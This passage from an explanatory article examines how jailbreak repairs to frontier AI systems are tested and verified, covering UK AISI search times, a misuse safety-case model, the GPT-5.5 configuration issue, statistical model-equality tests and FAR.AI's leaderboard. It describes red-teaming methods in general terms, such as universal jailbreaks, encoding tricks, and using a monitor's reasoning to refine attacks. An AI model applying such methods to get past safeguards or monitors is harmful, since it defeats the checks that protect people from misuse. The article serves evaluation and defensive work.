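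After release, many people can search at once. If one person took 60 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and 100 equally skilled people each searched for one hour, there would be an 81% chance that at least one succeeded. That chance would be lower if they all tried the same few ideas. But if someone who succeeded published the jailbreak, the others could use it without searching.

### UK AISI's search times

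UK AISI has used expert time to compare safeguards, although Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". The best-known comparison, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), covers two unnamed leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. In both cases an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the institute reported a roughly 40-fold increase in the effort required.

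Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and discoveries had arrived at a constant rate, the second search would have taken at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. But UK AISI presented the pair as an example of progress, so the pair may not be typical. The two times also measure different work, since the first expert applied a known attack and the second had to invent one.

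Progress has been uneven. Davies said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. According to AISI, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The institute found especially limited progress for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't repair the copies that other people hold, so a clean retest of a new version doesn't show whether those copies are still vulnerable.

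The institute attributes the improvement to companies' efforts on safeguards, including extra monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. In a public red-teaming competition, differences in general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break than the version testers last examined.

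When the UK government announced the findings, it said the time needed had "increased from minutes to several hours between model generations". That sentence leaves out that the comparison covered one pair of systems and one kind of misuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because a jailbroken answer may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

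In UK AISI's later tests, several hours of expert work were still enough to break leading systems, about 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex and six for GPT-5.5. Both tests concerned cyber misuse, so they can't show whether the biological trend has continued. The institute said in 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, but its blog listed no second edition through October 2026.

### Gödel's theorem and the limits of safeguards

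Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that this search can never end. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June, quoting Vassilev's conclusion that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

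The main theorem is about an idealised system that accepts text of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy divides possible prompts into acceptable and prohibited ones. The paper assumes that everything the system does is computation, and that a program called a checker accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it. It also argues that there are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless opening and telling the system to ignore it.

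The proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

A program could search through every prohibited prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one of these statements, then print the prompt that the statement describes. It would need only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n, so for a large enough n it would be much shorter than n bits. If it ever printed a prompt, that would be a contradiction, because no program that short can print a prompt for which the statement is true. The checker can therefore never accept any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

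The truths that the checker can't verify are about the length of programs. Vassilev concludes from them that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't show this. The bookshop's assistant can refuse a request without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A single rule that blocks every prompt would stop every attack, though it would make the assistant useless. A proof that no finite set of rules can keep attackers out would therefore have to include the requirement to answer legitimate requests, which Vassilev's proof leaves out.

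A second theorem applies the argument to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for every system covered by its trends report. Together, these two points are a better reason than the theorem to expect more jailbreaks.

Even if the theorem proved that every system has some jailbreak, that would be true before and after any repair, good or bad, so it couldn't show that a particular fix had failed. The theorem also doesn't identify a working attack or estimate how long one would take to find. The bedtime-story trick, and every trick like it, could have stopped working while some unrelated attack remained, so the theorem would rule out only a claim that no jailbreak is left.

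Vassilev still sees value in repairs. New rules make an attacker's work harder because prompts that got past the old ones may now fail. In its announcement, NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates and preparing to recover quickly from successful attacks. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

### From hours of testing to a risk claim

Whether an attack takes too much effort depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards, and a safety case is an argument meant to account for both. That argument may fail if the system's use or setting changes.

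*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could build a safety case. UK AISI staff co-wrote it. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent a particular route to serious harm. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each person fulfils over time. The developer grades the answers by comparing them with what the model would give without safeguards.

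The developer switches off account bans during this search and tests them separately. Each time the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds time to that tester's total. A second team determines how much to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

A mathematical model then converts these times into risk. It estimates the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as:

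R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages that chance over all attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI system and for a world with the protected system, and the difference is the risk the system adds.

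The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model would need 30 days to reach a 10% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards for the same requests would take another 60. The novice would then reach the 10% chance on day 90. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90, a tenth as many would reach that point. These numbers are invented, but they show how a repair that makes jailbreaks take longer to find could lower the risk even though some jailbreak still exists.

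A clean retest doesn't give the developer an attack time to enter in the calculation. On the constant-rate assumption, 18 hours without a successful attack support an average of only about six hours, so a cautious developer would enter six rather than 18. Most of the time a universal jailbreak takes is also spent finding it, since the attacker can reuse it for later requests. If someone publishes it, other attackers may need almost no time, and the average from the original search is no longer useful.

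Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the developer keep testing after release and respond before the estimated risk crosses a set limit. In their example, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. When they simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so one month was fast enough. However, they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and the simulation depended on example settings. A one-month response could come too late for harms that an attacker could carry out in a few days or with a handful of requests. They leave such cases to future work.

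The argument can fail at several earlier steps. The chosen requests may not represent what attackers would ask. The safeguards in the test may be stronger than those in use, or the model may behave differently during testing. The example also concerns novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't show that the system is safe from a well-funded group of specialists. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they could do. The paper calls its calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommends cautious estimates, but warns that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

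Repair is one of the safeguards in the example. The developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. The safety case therefore depends on those repairs working, and the developer has to support that assumption with separate tests.

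## Whether the version tested is the version in use

A retest gives evidence about the system the tester attacked. The public may be using a different one, because developers often supply special versions for testing and keep changing their products after release. In April 2026, a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking a fix for one of OpenAI's leading models.

### The GPT-5.5 case

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, UK AISI tested the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration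 because of "a configuration issue in the version provided".

The card does not describe the issue. An outdated model, a missing classifier or a wrong threshold would all fit the phrase.

News reports disagree about where the problem was. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places it in the deployed version, and Digital Today places it in the deployment environment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions a configuration issue but not where it was. Ordinary users may have had GPT-5.5 without part of the fix if the fault was in the public product, but they may have been unaffected if it was only in the testers' copy.

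The system card supports the second reading. "The version provided" most naturally means the version OpenAI gave to UK AISI, and the card describes the institute's work as pre-deployment testing. OpenAI published the card, including this sentence, on launch day, so the failed check can't have been a test of a product that had been public for some time. However, the card doesn't rule out the same fault in the public version.

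OpenAI released the model without the institute's confirmation, but it had other evidence from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. According to the card, the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it also reran UK AISI's jailbreak on that configuration. Before UK AISI could verify OpenAI's response to that jailbreak, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

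The repair may have worked, since UK AISI broke an earlier configuration and got no usable result on the final one. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, assumes that someone as skilled as the institute's testers could now break the model in "modestly more than six hours". That guess is reasonable because testers often find another way in, but nobody has published a search for weaknesses in the repaired system that could confirm it. OpenAI updated the card on 24 April without changing the passage about UK AISI.

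### What has to match

A retest's result applies to the public system only if the tested version matches that system in six respects. OpenAI's documents and the coverage of GPT-5.5 give examples of how each can differ.

- The model's weights have to be the same. Testers often receive a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints between 2 and 9 April. They differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on that.
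- The classifiers and their thresholds have to be the same. GPT-5.5 has a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower one, which decides what to block. If the fast one is less sensitive in the public product, some attacks will never reach the slower one.
- The system instructions have to be the same. These are texts that the developer places ahead of the user's request. OpenAI says it can change its own quickly, and it lets companies that build on its models customise the rules on when the model must ask the user for confirmation.
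- The route has to be the same. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported that the model was reaching ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex first. The API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, would follow. OpenAI's card described extra safeguards for the API only from 24 April, and the company's thresholds for acting against an account vary between products.
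- The user's level of access has to be the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three tiers. If a user asks for a working attack on a known software flaw, the public model refuses, but the middle tier supplies the code.
- The date matters because any of the other five can change after the test.

Testing a different version from the one in use can give a wrong result. A working repair may look like a failure if the testers' copy lacks a classifier that the public product has, and a failed repair may look like a success if their copy has an extra classifier. A tester with a trusted account could also mistake behaviour that the account permits for a jailbreak.

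Testing bodies sometimes want the tested version to differ from the one in use. For example, account bans were suspended when UK AISI tested OpenAI's systems. The institute could keep bans suspended during a long search for attacks, then repeat the best ones on the configuration that customers use.

### Version identifiers and signed records

The simplest way to confirm that the two versions match is for the developer to give each configuration its own identifier and for the tester to record it. A product name isn't precise enough. OpenAI's card says GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while Digital Watch, citing the institute's own publication, says two of ten. Neither account identifies the exact version, so a reader can't tell whether the institute tested a later checkpoint or ran the same one again.

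A cryptographic hash would identify a version more exactly. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. A developer could record hashes of the weights, classifiers and system instructions, along with the thresholds, product, access tier and date, and digitally sign the record so that anyone could detect a later alteration. The testing body could then compare the records for its test version and the public product without holding the weights.

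A signature on a configuration record shows only who made the record and that nobody has changed it since. A developer could sign the configuration it meant to run while its servers ran another one. This is a realistic danger because it could happen by mistake as easily as through dishonesty. To guard against it, software would have to produce the record from the running servers, and someone outside the company would need to check that software.

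Researchers have also built cryptographic proofs that a provider ran a particular model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, considered these too slow for large language models. In one system they cite, proving a single prediction by a model with 68 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, took 41 minutes.

*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes statistical comparisons from checks that use a shared random seed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and the seed is the number that determines those choices. A tester with the same model, request and seed can run the request again and compare the two answers. This requires the provider's cooperation and a trusted copy of the model, so it would suit a government body with deep access better than an ordinary customer.

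### Testing through an ordinary account

A tester can avoid much of this record-keeping by opening the product as a customer would and trying the old attack. Her request then passes through the same classifiers, instructions and settings as the public's, even if she doesn't know what they are. UK AISI could in principle have tried its jailbreak in ChatGPT after GPT-5.5's release, but OpenAI's system card reports no such test.

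The result of testing through an account would apply to only one product and one level of access. The developer might also ban the account before the tester had made enough attempts. OpenAI's usage policies forbid malicious cyber activity in all its products, so the tester would need permission. Ideally, the company would agree to the testing in general without knowing which accounts the testers were using or when.

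That secrecy matters because a provider can treat a test differently from ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the model it claims to be running, while giving everyone else a different model. Government testers have less reason to suspect this of a company that volunteered for testing, but such a company might still give known testers a special account for innocent reasons and forget that its settings differ.

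Test results for a public product can go out of date quickly. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had held up in its tests. Eight days later, OpenAI put a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT.

### Comparing models by their answers

A tester who can't inspect the weights can still compare the outputs of two systems. Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers who pay for a particular model but can't see what the provider runs. A provider may, for example, save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely.

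In the bookshop, the tester would give the repaired assistant and the public assistant the same 25 opening passages and ask each to continue every passage ten times. Because each assistant's answers vary, she would check whether answers from different assistants differ more than answers from the same one.

For each passage, she lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If S(P, P) is the average count for two answers from the repaired assistant, S(Q, Q) for two from the public assistant, and S(P, Q) for one from each, the distance between the assistants is:

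D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

Suppose two answers from the same assistant match in 12 places on average, for either assistant, but answers from different assistants match in nine. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both assistants were the same model, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the distance would be close to zero. The paper scales these counts, but the calculation is otherwise the same. Statisticians call this kind of distance a maximum mean discrepancy.

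To decide whether a distance of 6 is large, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again, repeating this many times. If the real distance is greater than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the assistants differ. When the assistants are the same, this method has a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that they differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered by quantization or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. It did much worse when the only change was from full to half precision. It detected every swap between models from different families, but only about three-quarters of swaps within Meta's Llama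 family.

The test also detected a change more than half the time after a Llama model was retrained with a single pass through 1,000 examples. It could detect retraining even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model to resist a jailbreak might likewise leave traces in its harmless text. If so, a tester could check for the repaired model without sending dangerous requests, although a smaller repair might leave no detectable trace.

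The researchers then examined 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven offered versions that differed from the models Meta had published. One service's version was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test alone couldn't explain why a version differed or show that it was less safe.

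Meta publishes its weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, but the method can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. UK AISI could save a few hundred harmless answers while it tests a repaired model, then put the same prompts to the public version. It would have to use the same settings for both, or it might mistake a change in settings for a change of model.

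A result of "no difference" is fairly weak evidence that the models are the same. With a power of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test finds no difference 95% of the time when the models are the same and about 23% of the time when one has changed, so the result is only about four times as likely if they are the same. The distance can also be zero for two models that differ, because counting matching characters misses many differences between texts. More answers and a wider range of prompts would make the test more likely to detect a change, but would not always help when the distance is zero.

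### Later tests and what they miss

Later researchers have tried to make such tests cheaper and more sensitive:

| Test | How it compares models | Reported result or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test (2025) | Takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answer ranks where chance would put it | Needs the trusted copy's word probabilities, so its developers aimed it at models with published weights |
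| *KBF* (2026) | Uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models |
| *API-TAIL* (2026) | Looks for answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any setting | Caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases |

*KBF*'s results are impressive, but by the formula for a clean retest, 16 clean checks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

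*API-TAIL* describes a test for detecting a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The test needs 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents, and had a false-alarm rate no higher than 6.9% on any of 26 ordinary, honest services. The same problem could arise without cheating if a developer introduced a repaired model gradually and one request in ten still went to the old one. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would then have an 88% chance of reaching the old model at least once. A tester who tried the jailbreak only a few times could easily miss the old model.

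All of these tests cover only the model, but a fix may lie outside it. Suppose the bookshop's developer fixes the bedtime-story trick by adding a classifier that blocks any answer naming the murderer. If the developer later switches the classifier off by accident, the trick will work again. Comparing answers to harmless questions would not reveal this, because the assistant would still discuss the first chapter exactly as before.

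*KBF* would be particularly unsuited to catching some of these faults. It was designed to detect a substituted model while ignoring legitimate changes in system instructions, settings and servers. But someone checking a jailbreak fix needs to know if the system instruction has changed, since that instruction may be the fix. A more sensitive test may raise an alarm over a change that has nothing to do with safety.

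To compare the classifiers on the test version and the public version, a testing body would need both prohibited and harmless prompts, as in an ordinary retest. With grey-box access, testers could compare the classifiers' outputs directly. Without it, they would see only whether they got an answer, and might not know whether a classifier had blocked the request or the model had refused it. Account bans would need a separate check, because a ban may depend on many requests over several days.

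If UK AISI had run a statistical comparison on GPT-5.5, it might have detected a wrong model but would probably have missed a classifier with the wrong threshold. OpenAI hasn't said what the configuration issue was, so outsiders can't tell which check would have caught it.

### Updates after a fix

A developer can also undo a fix after testers have verified it on the public system, for example by training the model further, loosening a threshold after complaints, or releasing a new product that sends requests around a classifier. The developer can make any of these changes without involving the people who worked on the fix.

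On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, into ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and in another product, ChatGPT Work. Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once, so a jailbreak report naming only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have referred to either.

OpenAI said it had implemented the same safeguards for the August models as for the earlier ones. This may well be true, because a classifier can stay in place when the model changes. But the document announcing the update reports no outside retest of the safeguards. A classifier that worked on the old model might do worse on the new one if the new model words its harmful answers differently or is easier to lead into long, indirect exchanges.

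OpenAI did publish tests of the August models with the system-level safeguards removed. On its test of cyber refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.981 to 0.999 on prompts taken from real use, but fell from 0.998 to 0.982 on synthetic ones. If those scores are the share of acceptable answers, unacceptable answers fell from 1.9% to 0.1% on the real prompts and rose from 0.2% to 1.8% on the synthetic ones. OpenAI gives no margin of error, so some of the change may be due to chance.

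There is a clearer example in OpenAI's tests for prohibited sexual content, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The figures below are the shares of answers that OpenAI judged not to be unsafe, for successive everyday models in ChatGPT:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.914 |

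The May update brought a large improvement, and the August model lost about half of it. OpenAI treats the drop from June to August as statistically significant. It says it also applies a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic content from reaching users, so the full product may be as safe as before. However, anyone who had verified the May improvement by testing the model would now have to test that safeguard instead.

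Average scores can also hide the return of a particular jailbreak. After an update, a model might refuse more of OpenAI's difficult prompts and still be vulnerable to an attack that an earlier version resisted. Testers would have to rerun the old attack to find out. How much they need to repeat depends on what changed. If the developer retrains the model, testers should rerun old jailbreaks and search for new ones. If the developer only changes a classifier's threshold, rerunning the attacks that classifier is supposed to stop would be a sensible start.

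The testing body first has to know about the update. The developer could agree to report changes to the weights, classifiers, instructions or access rules before they take effect, and to keep the old configuration available for comparison. The testing body would then label each verified fix with the identifier of the configuration it checked, so that anyone relying on the fix could see when that configuration was no longer in use.

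## The record of repeated testing and repair

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their safeguards over months while the companies repaired them. OpenAI added detail in its 2026 system cards. In each document a company describes its own repairs, so it matters whether the testers who found a vulnerability also confirmed that it was fixed.

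### The 2025 collaborations

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two separate projects. Anthropic describes its work with both bodies together.

| | CAISI and OpenAI | UK AISI and OpenAI | Both bodies and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | ChatGPT Agent | Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
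| Access | An early version, then the released product | Safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, the monitors' written reasoning | Safeguard prototypes, models with every level of protection from none to full, live classifier scores |
| What they found | Two vulnerabilities, combined into one attack | More than a dozen reported vulnerabilities | No total given, but five kinds of weakness described |
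| What the company says it did | Fixed the problem within one business day | Changed the product, its policy enforcement and its classifiers | Patched some weaknesses, redesigned part of the system, improved detection |
| Confirmation by the testers | None reported | A general judgement, relayed by OpenAI | None reported |

UK AISI almost certainly retested some of OpenAI's repairs. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The two met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the institute's findings. But OpenAI gives no results for individual repairs, so readers can't tell how many of the reported weaknesses the institute retested or how many still worked. OpenAI only paraphrases the institute's general view that the safeguards had become much stronger.

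CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release, so it could have repeated the attack on the product customers used once OpenAI announced the fix.

Anthropic's claims about its repairs vary in scope. It makes a narrow claim when it says it "patched" a weakness to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead the system. It makes a broader one about a universal jailbreak the testers built, which disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic says it responded by redesigning its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Its broadest claim is that its improved classifiers can catch requests written in cipher or with substituted characters "regardless of encoding method". No tester could try every encoding, and Anthropic gives no results for the ones people tried. The testers also used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic did not claim to have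 fixed that weakness and said only that it was using the discovery to improve its safeguards.

Since CAISI and UK AISI saw several versions of the classifiers, they probably tried some old attacks on newer versions. Anthropic doesn't report the result of any such retest, or the success rate of any attack before or after a repair. A success rate would be of little use to an attacker without the details of the attack, which companies have good reason to keep private. OpenAI published a success rate the following year.

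### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable public model, generally available on 9 July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three searches for jailbreaks: an automated search by OpenAI, one by four private red-teaming organisations, and one by UK AISI.

OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take an AI agent hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely affected its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI added mitigations.

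This is good evidence for the narrow claim, because OpenAI measured the same attack on the same benchmark before and after the repair, and the run without blocking shows that the attack would have succeeded on most tasks if the safeguards hadn't stopped it. It isn't evidence for the broad claim, because OpenAI used this attack to decide how to strengthen the system. The company also reports no scores for altered versions of the attack or for the next-best jailbreaks from its search.

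OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks the 0% is based on. Zero successes in 100 independent tasks would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 3%. OpenAI doesn't say how the repair affected legitimate work either, but it does say that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It adds that they can interfere with harmless users, who may then retry the request on a less capable model.

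The four private organisations had access from 3 June. They used a connection that behaved like the public product but also showed them the classifiers' verdicts and the monitoring model's written reasoning. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many findings there were, or whether the organisations tried their attacks again.

UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with the institute reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI improving the system in response. The institute saw the same internal information as the private testers and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, and it often developed one within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable.

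OpenAI says it most wants to stop jailbreaks that work throughout a long task. In its threat model, the company assumes that serious help with a cyber-attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would spend much more and get worse results than one whose jailbreak kept working.

By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI found. But OpenAI does not report how often those jailbreaks succeeded after the repairs, or whether the institute confirmed that they had stopped working. OpenAI does say that the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

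The earlier rounds gave the testing body reason to expect this. Each time it came back, OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to the last attacks, and the testing body found another way in. The old attacks may well have stopped working each time. If so, OpenAI's repairs were successful but narrow, and none of them blocked similar attacks.

The rounds might still have been getting harder. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or how long each took, and "within hours" could describe a jailbreak that took two hours or one that took nine. UK AISI's times for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 had shown no steady rise in the effort required, although the tests weren't identical.

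OpenAI's monitoring system seems to have missed cyber misuse more often than biological misuse. In OpenAI's own measurements on a deliberately difficult set of examples, it flagged 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. This is consistent with UK AISI's repeated success on cyber requests, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks exploited the same gaps.

OpenAI points out that UK AISI saw information that real attackers would not have. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why an attempt failed and can adjust the next one, so an outsider with the same skills would probably need longer to succeed.

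A longer search may reduce the risk by putting attackers off or giving OpenAI time to ban them, but this has less bearing on whether the repairs worked. An attacker who obtains a finished jailbreak may be able to use it without seeing the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI could measure how much the extra information helps by asking equally skilled teams to search with and without it, but it reports no such comparison.

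### FAR.AI's clean result

In the week of 13 July, days after the launch, FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol through its public API and found no universal jailbreak (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The testers assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,500 of these, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

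The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it worked on half of those, they ran it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it then worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

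The same attacks worked on two other companies' models. Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18 and 231. None worked on GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The successful attacks on Grok and Gemini show that the clean results weren't due to a broken test. FAR.AI also tested the public product, which most pre-release testers can't do.

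If a test of 1,000 random attacks finds no universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of the possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million combinations, that would be some 300,000 attacks. FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker drawing attacks at random from the same toolkit would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That figure doesn't apply to attackers with other tools or better ideas. Such estimates also depend heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, FAR.AI gives $24 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and $206 in one of the technical report's estimates.

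The scoring could also have hidden a successful attack. Three automated graders judged each answer, which counted as a success only if all three agreed. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. The rate was 11.4% for cyber requests and 33% for biological ones. If the graders missed successes at those rates throughout, an attack would have to work on about 85% of cyber requests to score 75%. An attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average and would usually fail to qualify.

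The graders' miss rate on OpenAI's models is unknown. People checking the graders reviewed 100 answers from GPT-5.5 and at first marked five as successful attacks, all of which the graders had missed. Reviewers who looked again without knowing the earlier verdicts decided that none of the five had succeeded, so there were no successful attacks from which to calculate a miss rate. The sample contained no answers from GPT-5.6 Sol.

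At least three explanations could reconcile FAR.AI's result with UK AISI's. The first is that OpenAI's fixes worked. UK AISI had attacked pre-launch versions, and FAR.AI attacked the version that resulted from those rounds of attacks and fixes.

The second is that FAR.AI's attacks were weaker. FAR.AI wrote them all in advance, sent each as a single message with at most a scripted follow-up, and didn't ask the model to carry out long tasks as an agent. It left out methods that adjust an attack based on the target's responses, including one Davies helped develop. Timm and colleagues say such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

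Access is the third possibility. UK AISI could see why its attempts failed, whereas FAR.AI saw only what any customer would see. Three further tests would separate these explanations, provided that each search had the same time limit:

| Test | If the fixes worked | If FAR.AI's attacks were weaker | If access made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's attacks on the version from before the fixes | Some succeed | None succeed | None succeed |
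| UK AISI's search of the launch version with ordinary access | Finds none | Finds jailbreaks | Finds none |
| UK AISI's search of the launch version with grey-box access | Finds none | Finds jailbreaks | Finds jailbreaks |

The answer may be a mixture, in which case the time each search took would be more informative than a yes or no. OpenAI could run the first test with little effort if it kept the old version, because the attacks already exist. If none of them worked on a version that UK AISI had broken, their failure on the launch version would not be evidence of whether the fixes worked.

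FAR.AI unintentionally came close to running that test when it tried the same attacks on GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. UK AISI had needed only six hours to break that model before its release, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards since UK AISI's test, so its repairs might explain the result. But because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either model, its results can't show that the newer one is better protected. UK AISI also expected that similar jailbreaks remained. Taken together, these findings make weaker attacks a more likely explanation than successful broad repairs. Nothing published so far shows how much the difference in access contributed.

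FAR.AI's method is more informative about less protected models, where it can detect changes between versions. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A developer that published only the biological result could claim a large improvement while the rest of the system was still as vulnerable as before.

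Timm and colleagues also give a practical reason to doubt narrow repairs. They rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact texts in wide circulation, and they say the underlying idea often still works in a new form.

### How long testers have

Each round of testing and repair takes time, and testers may be getting less of it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported in July 2026 that, according to Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release, but that period had shrunk to as little as five days. This is one executive's account of the industry, and he wasn't speaking of government testers or retests in particular.

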